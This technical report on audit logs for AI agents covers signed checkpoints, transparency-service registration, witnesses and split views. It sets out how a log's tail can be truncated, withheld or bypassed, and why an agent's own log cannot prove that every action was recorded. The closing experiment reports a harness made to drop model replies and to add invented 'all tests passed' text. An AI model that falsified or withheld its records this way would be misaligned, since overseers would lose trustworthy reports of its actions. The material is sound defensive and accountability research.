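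Fifteen minutes has some precedent as the default sealing interval in journald and in Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing*, the documentation for a platform that runs a device's software in separate virtual machines. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* estimates the extra storage at about 0.5% per sealing interval. These seals stay on the machine, so they are not a precedent for delivery to outsiders, but they leave a similar gap. Because journald seals whole periods rather than single entries, Dörre and Ottenhues consider tampering with events from just before a break-in outside its scope.

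A firm could reduce the most serious exposure without signing more often overall. Toraman's records carry a risk class, and the firm's software could sign and send a checkpoint straight after any record marked critical or irreversible. Those actions would then be exposed only until the checkpoint arrived. This would help an honest firm whose storage might later be attacked, but a dishonest firm could suppress the extra checkpoint.

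### Declared intervals and idle logs

Under Mih's draft, the producer declares a maximum interval between checkpoints, so a recipient can notice when one is missing but can't tell whether the cause is a network fault or a decision to hide something. This helps only a recipient who was expecting the checkpoint when it was due. An auditor who first hears of the log in September has to ask the firm for the whole series, and the firm can sign the missing checkpoints that day with dates from June. The draft also sets no limit on the interval, so a producer could declare a year and comply. The client should agree on the interval in the contract and collect the checkpoints as they fall due.

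If the firm signs a checkpoint only when there are new records, an outsider can't tell a week when the agent was idle from a week whose records were withheld. The IETF's Certificate Transparency specification deals with the same problem by requiring a log that has received nothing during a set period to sign the same tree again with a new timestamp. Mih's rules allow this, since a checkpoint may be the same size as the previous one. Journald's truncation flaw arose in the same way, because a period without entries produced no seal.

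An idle checkpoint can be false, since the firm could keep signing record 7 as the head while the agent buys monitors. But the client may later be able to use the false checkpoint as evidence. Suppose the client receives a checkpoint on 13 June that still gives record 7 as the head, and a bank statement shows that the second payment went out on 12 June. The firm can no longer argue that the payment was in the log on 13 June and that a disk failure destroyed the record in July. It has to explain why the log did not contain the payment.

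Idle checkpoints can't continue forever, because firms retire agents. When a certificate log shuts down, its operator publishes a final signed head and can then destroy the private key. An agent log could end the same way. An auditor who got the final head from an outside source could treat any shorter log as incomplete. If the checkpoints stopped without a final head, the auditor would still have reason to be suspicious.

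### Maximum ages and random challenges

A maximum age for checkpoints narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. An auditor who accepts checkpoints up to an hour old can still miss about 200 records from the example agent, even if the signer dates everything honestly.

Age limits suit live monitoring better than disputes. For access records, Farley recommends that a verifier reject one older than 24 hours when someone offers it as a current authorisation. For an audit of past events, the verifier should instead report the age and leave the decision to the reader. The same seems right for checkpoints. In September, a 24-hour limit would rule out both A and B, although the auditor needs B.

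The auditor can avoid relying on the signer's clock by asking for a signature over a new random number and the current head. With Toraman's format the answer has to be a separate message, while Mih's checkpoints allow additional fields. The challenge works well when the presenter is not the signer. If a platform vendor signs the records and its customer hands over a shortened copy, the vendor's answer will give the true head and expose the cut. If the firm holds the key, it can name record 7 as the head as easily as record 11. The auditor then has a recent signed statement that will contradict B if B ever turns up, but learns nothing new about the tail. The method also requires the signer to be online, be willing to answer and still have the key.

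Certificate Transparency limits how often a log may sign new heads, because a log that signed a different head for each query could use the heads to tag individual clients. This risk matters little in a dispute, where the firm already knows who the auditor is.

### Copies the presenter does not control

The most useful change is for the auditor to get checkpoints from someone other than the firm. If the firm's software had emailed each checkpoint to the client as it was signed, the client would hold B, and the firm could not take it back. Farley writes that a commitment constrains the issuer only after it reaches "somewhere that issuer cannot later rewrite".

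The client has an interest in the dispute, but it cannot forge a checkpoint without the firm's key. It can only hide or lose one, so the auditor can accept B from the client as readily as from someone with no stake in the dispute. A supplier, an insurer or a transparency service could also keep copies. The firm's own backup server doesn't qualify as an independent witness, and Mih calls a witness run by the producer a replica.

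*Accountability of Things* spreads the job among many people. Whenever someone uses a smart device, their software requests a receipt for the resulting log entry, and auditors collect these receipts. No single party has to be trusted, but the scheme needs at least one honest auditor who sees all the receipts. An auditor who saw only half might lack the one for a deleted entry.

Another option is to send the records themselves to another machine. Ghaf's documentation says that sealing cannot stop an attacker from deleting an entire journal, and suggests forwarding the log to a remote machine to reduce the harm. If the software forwards each record immediately, only records that have not yet been delivered can go missing. But the recipient then sees everything the agent did, which a firm with several clients may find unacceptable.

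Records kept by counterparties can fill part of the gap that checkpoints leave. The supplier has the order for 60 monitors and the bank has the payment, whether or not anyone signed B. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) lets the party that calls a tool sign the record of the call too. If both sides keep the signed record, neither can make it disappear alone, but the second signature is optional. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) compares a data source's own activity counters with the access records for the same period and reports activity that left no record.

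Only some actions have a counterparty. Comparing two quotes or refusing a payment may leave no record outside the firm. When a bank statement lists a payment that is absent from the log, the auditor still has to find out whether someone removed the entry or nobody wrote it.

### Formats that need no outside service

Most of these remedies require an outsider who can receive checkpoints, and Sahu's draft is for deployments that may not have one. Some agents run on isolated networks that cannot reach a transparency service. Others can reach one, but the auditor has no reason to trust it. Sahu therefore leaves outside anchors optional for anyone who doesn't need to detect truncation.

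This is a reasonable choice. If every record needed outside confirmation to be valid, an isolated machine could produce no valid records, and its operator would lose the protection against edits. The check will also still work in ten years, even if the service has closed. Sahu reports that commercial macOS software already uses the format on people's own devices and in company fleets. Laptops are often offline, and a checkpoint signed on an eight-hour flight may not be delivered for eight hours. With that delay, up to 1,650 records would be uncovered at the example's rate and interval. On a network with no outside connection, no record is covered unless someone carries a checkpoint out.

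Many questions don't depend on the tail. If the client asks whether the agent stayed within the limit when it bought the first 40 monitors, records 0 to 7 contain the firm's signed answer, whatever came later. The tail matters when someone claims that something never happened, such as a purchase from an unapproved supplier.

A deployment with only the records and a trusted key is in this position:

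| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| A holder of this key signed these records | Yes |
| Nobody without the key edited these records or removed any from before the last one shown | Yes |
| The key's owner has not rewritten the log | No |
| These are all the records in the log | No |
| The agent has done nothing since the last record | No |

Sahu's draft makes stronger claims in places. It lists "this log has not been altered since it was written" among the claims the format supports, and it states that the chain proves that nobody removed a recorded entry. But its next paragraph explains how to remove the most recent entries unnoticed. Under Farley's safer rule, a verifier without an outside commitment reports that it checked only integrity and does not call the set complete.

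Some anchors also work in isolation. The minimum Sahu describes is a signed statement of the log's identity, its record count and the hash of its head, which a machine can produce without a network. Defining this statement in the current format, instead of in a future revision, would not have disadvantaged offline users. An inspector who visits an isolated plant once a month could carry the statement away on paper. At the next visit, the inspector could check that the log still contained everything it had held a month earlier, though not that it contained everything written since.

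## What registration with a transparency service changes

A transparency service can keep checkpoints that the firm would later prefer to withhold. The firm's software sends each checkpoint to the service, which adds it to its own append-only log and returns a registration receipt, a signed proof of the entry. The service's log contains statements from many customers and is separate from the purchasing log, which the firm runs and which contains action records. How much the auditor gains depends mostly on who reads the service's log.

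### One checkpoint through registration

Checkpoint B can't go through this process in Toraman's format, which is plain JSON. Signed statements under RFC 9943 use COSE, a standard for signing compact binary data, and Toraman's registration rules cover only action records. Mih's checkpoints use COSE from the start, so suppose that the firm issues B in Mih's format, with 12 as the log's size and 8 as the previous size. Birkholz and colleagues set out these steps in RFC 9943:

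1. The firm's software builds the signed statement from a payload (the checkpoint), two headers and a signature. The signature covers the protected header but not the unprotected one. The protected header must identify the issuer and the subject in two fields called `iss` and `sub`. For B, these might be `firm.example` and `purchasing-17`.
2. The software authenticates itself to the service and submits the statement. The service checks the firm's signature against a key it trusts for that issuer and confirms that the required header fields are present.
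3. The service applies its registration policy, which contains any further conditions for entry.
4. The service empties the unprotected header and adds the statement to its log.
5. The service returns the registration receipt, which it must not release before the statement is in the log.

The policy in step 3 can accept every authenticated submission. But the service has to register the policy as a signed statement in its own log, along with the list of keys or certificates it trusts, so that an auditor can repeat the checks later. The service doesn't have to inspect the payload, and the firm may encrypt it. An ordinary service therefore verifies that the firm signed something about `purchasing-17`, but may not identify it as a checkpoint.

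*Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*, a separate draft by Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026), defines the messages for these steps. Registration can take many seconds or longer, so the service may answer with a web address where the firm's software can collect the receipt later. The software should collect it, because if registration fails unnoticed, the firm will wrongly believe that an outsider holds B.

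### What the receipt proves

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, IETF RFC 9942) defines the receipt's format. A receipt for B contains the service's signature and an inclusion proof, which consists of the size of the service's log, B's position in it and a short list of hashes. The receipt normally leaves out the root of the service's Merkle tree, so that the verifier must compute the root rather than accept a supplied one.

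Suppose B is the ninth entry in a new service's log. The log has size 9 and B is at position 8, counting from zero. The tree splits after the first eight entries, so the proof is a single hash $P$, the root of those eight. If $e$ is the registered statement, the auditor's software computes

$$\ell = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, e), \qquad R = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, P \,\|\, \ell)$$

and then checks the service's signature over $R$. If the firm had changed the size in the statement from 12 to 8 after registration, $\ell$ and $R$ would both be different and the signature would fail. In a service's log of a million entries, the list has at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

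The firm can attach the receipt to the statement's unprotected header without breaking its own signature. The auditor can then check both signatures offline if they already have the service's public key. In the June 2026 interface draft, Birkholz and colleagues require anyone who relies on a receipt to keep that key for as long as they may need it. Services should also keep old public keys available, but a service may shut down before a dispute is settled.

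A receipt does not necessarily contain a date. Under RFC 9943, the service records when it added the statement, but neither RFC requires a time field in the receipt. An auditor who wants to prove that B existed in June should check, before there is a dispute, that the service signs a time.

### Registering every record or only checkpoints

The firm could register each action record instead of occasional checkpoints, as Toraman's August draft provides for. A registered record also works as a checkpoint, because it contains its own sequence number and hash. If the service's log contains record 11, a purchasing log that ends at record 8 conflicts with that log.

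Toraman's rules require the service to check the record inside the envelope as well as the envelope. The two can have different signers, so without this check a trusted customer could get a registration receipt for a forged record. The service also compares the subject with the log name in the record, which stops the firm from registering a record of one log under another log's name. If the service can't find the key for the record's own signature, it must refuse to register the record. Toraman considered letting it register the record as unchecked, but the format has no field for that status.

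With the example agent's 200 records an hour, a checkpoint every 15 minutes and a one-minute delivery delay, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Every action record | Only checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations a day | 4,800 | 96 |
| Most records uncovered at one moment | About 3 | About 53 |
| What readers of the service's log may see | The issuer, log name, agent, type of action, verdict and times | The issuer, log name, number of records and times |
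| If the firm deletes records 8 to 11 | The service may still have them | The service has only a commitment to them |

The service can add statements in batches and issue the receipts together, which reduces its work per record. The firm still has to sign and submit 4,800 statements.

Privacy is probably the stronger argument for checkpoints. Toraman's records replace the details of each action with a hash, but someone who suspects the agent paid one of a few likely amounts can hash each candidate and compare. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The record may also name the agent and the approver, and nobody can remove it from the service's log later. RFC 9943 lets an issuer register a hash in place of a sensitive payload, but Toraman's rules don't, because the service has to read the record to check it.

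Checkpoints still disclose `iss` and `sub` to anyone who can read the service's log, so a log name that contains the client's name reveals the business relationship. Steele and colleagues point out that receipts can also reveal the size of the service's log. In their example, the log holds only notices of security breaches, so each receipt shows how many breaches came before. A service that registered only one firm's checkpoints would reveal that firm's activity in the same way.

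If the firm registers every record, the auditor may be able to look up a particular action without the firm's help. A service that registers only checkpoints can't provide this because, as Mih explains, it never held the entries. The firm or someone else with a copy has to supply the record and a proof that it belongs to the committed log. If the firm deletes records 8 to 11, the registered checkpoint shows that the log once had twelve entries, but the auditor still doesn't know what the agent bought. Even a service that registers every record may not be able to supply them, since RFC 9943 allows it to keep only hashes. A firm that wants this benefit should ask what the service stores.

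### A receipt from the presenter

Suppose the firm registered both A and B on time. In September it gives the auditor records 0 to 7, checkpoint A and the registration receipt for A. The records are valid and match A exactly, and the receipt proves A is in the service's log. B is in the same log, but nothing the firm handed over refers to it.

A receipt has a better signer than a checkpoint, but its inclusion proof concerns only one entry. The presenter still chooses which entry to prove, just as it chooses which checkpoint to hand over. Toraman therefore counts the receipt as evidence supplied by the presenter.

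A recent receipt doesn't solve this. The interface draft lets anyone who knows an entry's location request a fresh receipt for it, which is useful when the service has replaced its key. The firm could request one for A in September. The new receipt would show a larger log size and perhaps a September date, so A would look like the current checkpoint, although the receipt would prove only that A was still in the service's log.

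Registration protects the auditor against backdating if the client's contract recognises only registered checkpoints. A firm that signs a new checkpoint for record 7 in September and dates it June would then also need a June receipt, which it can't get from an honest service. Birkholz and colleagues similarly advise relying parties to accept a signed statement only if they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust.

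To rule out a later checkpoint, the auditor would need a proof that the service's log contains no further statement about `purchasing-17`. Steele and colleagues mention that some data structures may support proofs of absence, but the only structure they specify is the Merkle tree from Certificate Transparency, which supports inclusion and consistency proofs. That tree keeps entries in order of arrival, so a later statement about `purchasing-17` could be anywhere after A, and someone has to read those entries to find it.

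### Asking the service directly

An auditor who reads the service's log can find B without the firm's cooperation and see that it conflicts with the eight-record log the firm presented. The main benefit of registration for detecting a missing tail is that the firm can no longer hide a registered checkpoint by leaving it out of the folder.

RFC 9943 expects relying parties to use the subject field to identify all the statements about one subject. The May 2026 version of the interface draft, also by Birkholz and colleagues, lets a client fetch the service's public keys, register a statement, check on a registration and fetch a receipt by the entry's identifier. It has no search by subject and no way to ask for the latest statement. The IETF's steering group asked for a revision that month. The June revision changed how a client waits for a receipt but didn't add a search.

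An auditor who had B's identifier would also get only the receipt from these requests, not B itself. A service may offer its own search, or someone may run a searchable index alongside it, which RFC 9943 allows. Otherwise the auditor needs permission to read the whole log and must go through every customer's entries. The client should find out which of these is possible before agreeing to a service.

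A request for the latest statement could also give the wrong answer. RFC 9943 warns that entries may not be in the order in which issuers signed them, and the interface draft says there is no particular harm in submitting the same statement twice. The firm could therefore register B in June and submit A again in August, which would make A the newest entry about `purchasing-17`. The auditor should ask for every statement about the log and compare the presented records with each checkpoint, or at least with the one that covers the most records.

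The search has to use the issuer and the subject together, since another firm may also have a log called `purchasing-17`. It will miss anything the firm registered under another name or with another service, and RFC 9943 doesn't require an issuer to register everything it signs. The contract should therefore name the service, the issuer and the log, and set how often checkpoints are due. If the auditor then finds no checkpoint after A, the firm has breached the contract.

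A client who received B by email could register it without the firm, if the service accepts the client as a submitter, because RFC 9943 separates the party that submits a statement from the party that signed it. The firm's signature on B would still be valid. An outside party would then hold a second copy of B, and if the service signs a time, the client would also have proof that B existed at that time.

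### Services that check continuity

An ordinary service will register checkpoints that contradict each other. Suppose the firm registers checkpoint A for eight records and checkpoint B for twelve. It then cuts the log back to record 7, lets the agent write a different record 8, and registers checkpoint C for the resulting nine records. The firm's signature is valid on all three, so the service issues a receipt for each. Someone who reads all three statements will see the log shrink from twelve records to nine, but someone who receives only C and its receipt will not.

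Mih distinguishes plain registration, which confirms that a checkpoint existed at some time, from registration by a service that also checks continuity. Like Mih's witnesses, the second kind of service refuses a checkpoint that doesn't follow on from the last one it accepted for that issuer and log name.

The firm can't get C past this check. If C names A as its predecessor, the service refuses it because the last accepted checkpoint was B. If C names B, Mih's rules forbid it because C's size of nine is smaller than B's size of twelve.

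The firm can still give the auditor A with its genuine June receipt, because a continuity check controls only what enters the service's log. The auditor needs both the check and the ability to search the log.

RFC 9943 allows such a check, because a registration policy may depend on the current state of the service's log and the service may read the payload. But the receipt looks the same whether or not the service makes the check. Mih wants verifiers to know which kind of service issued the receipt, but adds no field to it for that information. The best place to look is the registration policy, which the service must publish in its own log.

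*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a comparable policy for action records. It covers the hash chain, the order of timestamps and the completeness of the sequence. An independent custodian of evidence runs the service. Such a policy could stop the firm from registering record 9 without record 8, but it can't reveal that record 12 is missing if the firm never sends it.

### Two versions of the service's log

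Everything so far assumes an honest service. Suppose instead that the service's operator wants to help the firm, or that someone has stolen the service's signing key. The service's log has 100 entries when B arrives, and the operator continues it in two versions:

| Who sees it | Entries 0–99 | Entry 100 | Root after 101 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | Shared, including A | B | $R$ |
| The auditor | Shared, including A | Another customer's statement | $R'$ |

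The service signs both roots. The client has a valid receipt for B, while the auditor searches a log that looks complete and finds only A. This is a split view, a form of equivocation by the service about its own log. The firm can equivocate about the purchasing log in the same way. A continuity check doesn't protect against the split view, because the dishonest service performs the check.

The operator now has to keep the two versions separate permanently. If the client sends its receipt to the auditor, the auditor can compute $R$ from the receipt and the statement, then ask for a consistency proof from $R$ to the latest root in the auditor's own version. The operator can't produce a valid one, because the auditor's version doesn't begin with the 101 entries under $R$, which include B.

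In this case the service has signed two different roots for the same size of log. Anyone with its public key can confirm that, so the auditor doesn't need a proof. As with a conflict in the purchasing log, the signatures show that the service contradicted itself but not why.

RFC 9943 also allows a legitimate operator to discard entries if someone steals the key that signs receipts. The service can then roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue with new keys. A checkpoint registered after that point would disappear, and its receipt would no longer match the log. Anyone who depends on a registration should keep the statement as well as the receipt, so that they can register the statement again.

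Steele and colleagues define a signed consistency receipt for the general case, where the two roots are for different log sizes. The receipt contains both sizes and the connecting hashes, and the service signs the newer root. The verifier checks the signature first and then the hashes. Steele and colleagues recommend that software report a single result for both checks, so that nobody accepts an invalid proof because its signature is valid.

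RFC 9943 requires a transparency service to support inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. The May interface draft lists divergent proofs among the most serious threats to a transparency service, yet it defines no request for a consistency proof. If a service implements only the minimum, the auditor would have to download all the entries and recompute the roots to check consistency.

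### An old version of the service's log

A dishonest service can stop showing the auditor new entries, without having to create two versions of the log. If the auditor asks in September, the operator can present the service's log as it stood just before B arrived, with 100 entries and a genuine signed root. A consistency proof from that root to the client's root $R$ will succeed, because the older log is the beginning of the newer one.

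This is also truncation, but of the service's log instead of the firm's. The auditor needs a more recent root from someone other than the service, such as the client's receipt for B.

### Monitors and witnesses

A monitor is a party that regularly downloads a service's signed roots and entries. It checks that each root extends the last and can rebuild the tree to confirm that the roots match the entries. It can also watch for particular entries, so the client could ask for an alert whenever a statement about `purchasing-17` appears. The alert would reveal B even if the service later hid it from the auditor.

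A monitor that sees only one version of the log will find nothing wrong with it. To detect a split view, the monitor has to compare its roots with those that other people received. That comparison may not happen, because the victim of a split view has no particular reason to send a normal-looking root to anyone.

Witnesses avoid this by making the comparison before anyone relies on a root. Mih's witnesses check the firm's checkpoints, and the same method works for the service's roots. The service sends each new root to several witnesses. Each witness checks that the root extends the last one it signed, then signs it. The client and the auditor accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

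The number of signatures required makes a large difference. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses and everyone insists on signatures from at least $k$ of them. Two incompatible versions of the log would each need $k$ signatures. At least

$$2k - n$$

witnesses must then have signed both. An honest witness never does so, because no valid consistency proof connects the two versions. If at most $f$ witnesses are dishonest, a split view is impossible whenever $2k - n > f$.

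If three of five witnesses must sign, the two groups overlap in at least one witness, so a single dishonest witness could be enough. If four must sign, the groups overlap in at least three, and the operator would have to corrupt three witnesses. Requiring four signatures also makes the service less reliable, because it can't get a new root accepted if two witnesses are offline.

Mih argues that a producer who keeps two histories must control or isolate every witness that a verifier consults. This is true of each verifier separately, but if the client consults two witnesses and the auditor consults two others, the producer can show each pair a different history without corrupting any of them. Independent witnesses help most when verifiers consult overlapping groups.

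Witnesses also have to be independent. Five witnesses on servers that one company administers are little better than one. Running a witness takes few resources, since it needs only the last root and a short proof for each new root, and Mih expects this to make larger numbers of witnesses practical. Developers use dummy witnesses for testing. Mih requires their signatures to carry a special mark so that a verifier never counts them as real.

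Each witness also has to date its signature so that the auditor can detect an old version of the log. Without dates, the auditor can't tell an old root with five valid witness signatures from a new one. If the auditor accepts only roots that enough witnesses signed within the past hour, the service can hide at most roughly the last hour of entries.

If privacy rules let only the firm, the client and a few auditors read the service's entries, few parties can monitor it. Witnesses can still check its roots without reading the entries, but they can't tell whether the service registered a contradictory checkpoint or ignored its own policy.

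### Certificate Transparency as a precedent

Certificate Transparency is the largest working example of this approach. Birkholz and colleagues describe their architecture as a generalisation of it, with certificate authorities as the issuers, certificates as the signed statements and certificate logs as the transparency services. A certificate log usually returns a signed promise to add the certificate soon, whereas a service under RFC 9943 must add the statement before it releases the receipt.

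The Venafi and TrustAsia incidents are good evidence that outsiders can catch inconsistent roots without the operator admitting a fault. Ayer caught the incorrect head that Venafi published, even though the company stopped the server within minutes.

Monitors would not necessarily catch a deliberate split view. Those incidents were accidents, and the faulty heads were available to people who collected them. A dishonest operator would give monitors a clean version and show the other one only to its target. A web browser typically checks that a certificate comes with signed timestamps from approved logs, but doesn't compare the logs' heads with those that other people have seen, so it probably wouldn't detect a false version.

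Certificate logs also face outside pressure that agent logs don't. Browser makers require website certificates to be in approved logs and can stop trusting a log that misbehaves, as Chrome did with TrustAsia's. Volunteers and companies watch these logs because the web depends on them. Only the client has a comparable reason to watch a service that holds one firm's purchasing checkpoints. RFC 9943 leaves the consequences of equivocation to each application, so the client's contract has to specify who monitors the service and what happens if it equivocates.

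### A claim that Toraman withdrew

The first version of Toraman's draft made another error by confusing registration with monitoring. In June 2026, Toraman wrote that registering an action record would provide non-equivocation, a guarantee that everyone sees the same history. Toraman also promised protection against a missing tail in the abstract.

Toraman withdrew this claim in the August version and now claims only that registration provides signed proof from a third party that a statement is in that party's log. Non-equivocation also requires consistency proofs and someone to monitor the log, and the draft specifies neither. When Toraman reviewed the accompanying code, it still contained a comment promising an outside safeguard against equivocation.

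Toraman reported in August that nobody had published a reproducible registration of these records with an external service. The software left out the issuer and subject fields that RFC 9943 requires, so a service that followed the standard could refuse its records. The verifier also had no mode for checking those fields. A firm that plans to rely on this profile should ask for a demonstration in which an outside service registers a record and someone else's software verifies the receipt.

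### What each arrangement detects

Even the strongest arrangement leaves the newest records uncovered until the next checkpoint reaches the service. The table is for an auditor who has authenticated every checkpoint and, from the fourth row on, can also read all the statements about the purchasing log.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | Edits and gaps by someone without the signing key | Any missing tail |
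| A checkpoint from the presenter | A log cut before that checkpoint's head | A cut that the presenter matched with an older checkpoint |
| The same checkpoint with a registration receipt | Also a backdated checkpoint, if the receipt has a signed time | Later checkpoints that the presenter withholds |
| The auditor searches the service's log | A log cut before the head of any registered checkpoint | Checkpoints that nobody registered there |
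| The service also checks continuity | Also an attempt to register a shortened or rewritten log, which the service refuses | Dishonesty by the service |
| A monitored service | Also changes to the version of the service's log that the monitor sees | A different version shown only to the auditor |
| A monitored service with independent witnesses | Also a split view, and an outdated view if the witnesses date their signatures | Collusion by enough of the witnesses |

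## Actions that never entered the log

Suppose the purchasing agent had bought the second batch of monitors on a supplier's website with a stored company card, and the logging software never handled the order. The log would end at record 7. Even if the firm signed every checkpoint on time and independent witnesses confirmed each one, the log would match them all without containing the second purchase.

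### Integrity, completeness and coverage

| Property | When it holds | How the purchasing log could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the recorded entries | The firm lowers the payment in record 6 |
| Completeness of the committed sequence | No entry that a checkpoint commits to is missing | The firm signs checkpoint B, then deletes records 9 to 11 |
| Coverage | Every action has a record | The agent pays by a route that the logging software doesn't see |

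A checkpoint helps an auditor test the first two properties. It can't help with coverage, because an action without a record doesn't change any hash.

Authors use "completeness" to mean different things. Mih claims completeness for a witnessed log but means only that the committed sequence is complete, and acknowledges that such a log doesn't show that the producer appended every record it created. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness, meaning coverage, as a non-goal of their recorder.

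Zhang argues that PunkGo's log is complete, but only for actions that pass a permission check and fit the agent's resource budget. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions. PunkGo logged the other 15 and, by design, kept no record of the five. Sharif's format would have recorded those five as "denied", which matters to a client who asks whether the agent tried to buy from an unapproved supplier. PunkGo also has no entry for a command if the agent never submits the result, because the agent runs commands itself and submits the results afterward.

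### A second log

The firm could also record every action but show the auditor only some of the records. Suppose its software writes approved purchases to `purchasing-17` and all others to `purchasing-18`. Both logs start at record 0 and have valid links, valid signatures, and checkpoints that arrive on time. The auditor receives only `purchasing-17`, which matches its latest checkpoint and contains no reference to the other log.

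Mih accepts that a witnessed log may not be the producer's only log. The client's contract could require the firm to record all of the agent's purchases in `purchasing-17`. This would make the second log a breach, but wouldn't reveal it. An auditor who searches a transparency service for everything the firm registered, under any log name, might find checkpoints for `purchasing-18`. But a firm that wanted to hide that log would not register its checkpoints.

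### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues prove that better signatures or checkpoints can't close this gap. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
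- A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records.
- A decision rule reads some of the records and returns SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or UNDECIDABLE. It is sound if it returns SUPPORTED only when the claim is true and CONTRADICTED only when it is false.

Suppose the firm claims that every purchase the agent made in June came from an approved supplier. Two of the possible worlds are:

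| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Bought 40 monitors from an approved supplier | Did the same, then bought 60 from an unapproved one |
| Agent log | Records 0 to 7 | Records 0 to 7 |
| Checkpoint held by the client | A | A |
| The firm's claim | True | False |

By their lemma, a sound rule must return UNDECIDABLE if it reads the same records in two worlds and the claim is true in only one of them. The rule gives the same verdict in both worlds because its input is the same, so SUPPORTED would be wrong in World 2, where the claim is false, and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in World 1, where it is true.

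A corollary extends this to all worlds. If in every world the agent could have taken one more action that violates the claim, without changing the independent records the rule reads, then a sound rule never returns SUPPORTED. If the claim is already false, SUPPORTED is wrong. If it is true, there is another world where the agent also takes a violating action and the audited party leaves it out of its log. The records are the same in that world but the claim is false, so the lemma applies.

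Another corollary is that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the entries that the audited party submits can't justify SUPPORTED either, because the unlogged action changes none of them. More frequent checkpoints or more witnesses don't help, because they commit to the same submitted entries.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence. If the firm's policy requires approval for every purchase, it is enough to have one authenticated purchase by the agent and a complete approval log with no matching entry.

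### What the proof assumes

The model assumes that the audited party never invents records, but a real firm can. Dropping this assumption doesn't make checkpoints more useful, because it adds possible worlds without removing either of the two in the table. It does weaken a contradiction that relies on the agent's own entry as evidence that an action took place. Similarly, if the independent writer were unreliable, conclusions based on its records would be less certain, and the agent's log would be no more informative.

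The corollaries depend mainly on the premise that the agent could have acted without changing any independent record, which is sometimes false. If the agent can pay only from one bank account and the auditor has the bank's complete statement, an unlogged payment would appear there, so the corollaries don't rule out support for a claim about payments. Zhao and colleagues say their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an independent record must also be one that no relevant action can bypass.

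The proof also concerns certainty, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave sampling aside. An auditor who checks a random sample of suppliers and finds no unlogged orders has some evidence of coverage, but the model would still return UNDECIDABLE because an unlogged order could exist outside the sample. The result rules out proving coverage from the agent's log, but wider evidence may still make an auditor reasonably confident of it.

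### Three logged emails and four deliveries

One example is the document agent that Zhao and colleagues invented, which sends emails for a firm. The firm's policy requires a grant for every email with an attachment that the agent sends outside the firm. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every external delivery.

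For one email, the three records agree. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, and the recipient and hash match. The auditor can conclude that this email met the policy without relying on the agent's log alone.

Later the auditor receives a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes its checks and records three external emails with attachments. The gateway shows four such emails from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

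The verdict on the fourth email, an apparent violation, is UNDECIDABLE because the policy covers only emails that the agent sent, and the account is shared. The gateway could show whether the agent sent it by recording which program sent each email. If the agent did send it and the grant log was complete, the missing grant would contradict the claim that all the agent's emails met the policy.

No outsider holds a checkpoint of this log. If the client had received one soon after the fourth email, it would help the auditor investigate a lost entry. A conflict between the checkpoint's head and the log would make a deleted entry more likely, while an exact match would mean the entry was already missing when the firm signed the checkpoint. The auditor could not tell from either result who sent the email.

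### An experiment with coding agents

Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Hearsay* studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent's tools and usually write its log. In the experiment, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

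They ran a coding harness called aider with the model Claude Sonnet 5 on fourteen programming tasks. Eight recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. They added a hash chain to aider's record and made the harness write falsely in two ways:

- In 14 runs, it left the model's first reply out of the record.
- In another 14 runs, it added a closing paragraph that the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed.

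The hash chain verified every time. Software outside the harness kept a separate ledger of all messages to and from the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. A check for ledger entries missing from aider's record found all 14 omitted replies, and a check for passages in the record that were missing from the ledger found all 14 invented paragraphs. Neither flagged anything in 28 ordinary aider runs.

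Having a model read the records was a poor substitute for checking the ledger. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether each record was faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

### What 28 runs can support

The hash chain covers whatever the harness writes, so it would also have verified in 28,000 runs. Its result of 0 out of 28 is therefore not an estimate of how often hash chains miss such falsehoods.

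The ledger detected the falsehoods in 28 out of 28 runs, but the experiment covered only one harness, one model and two kinds of falsehood that the researchers had designed themselves. Dai and colleagues call it their easiest test. Even if the runs were a random sample, 14 successes in 14 attempts would be compatible with a true detection rate just under 80% for either kind. The runs are not a random sample of the ways a firm might falsify a log, so the experiment shows that an outside record can catch these falsehoods, but not how often it would catch a firm that chose its own.

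Later tests in the same paper are more informative. In one, Dai and colleagues finalized the detection rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5, then altered 66 of the resulting records. The checks found 64 of the alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions, and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another test, the checks found 109 of 115 altered records in five formats. But if the checks had allowed only the exceptions that the researchers named in advance, they would also have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals.

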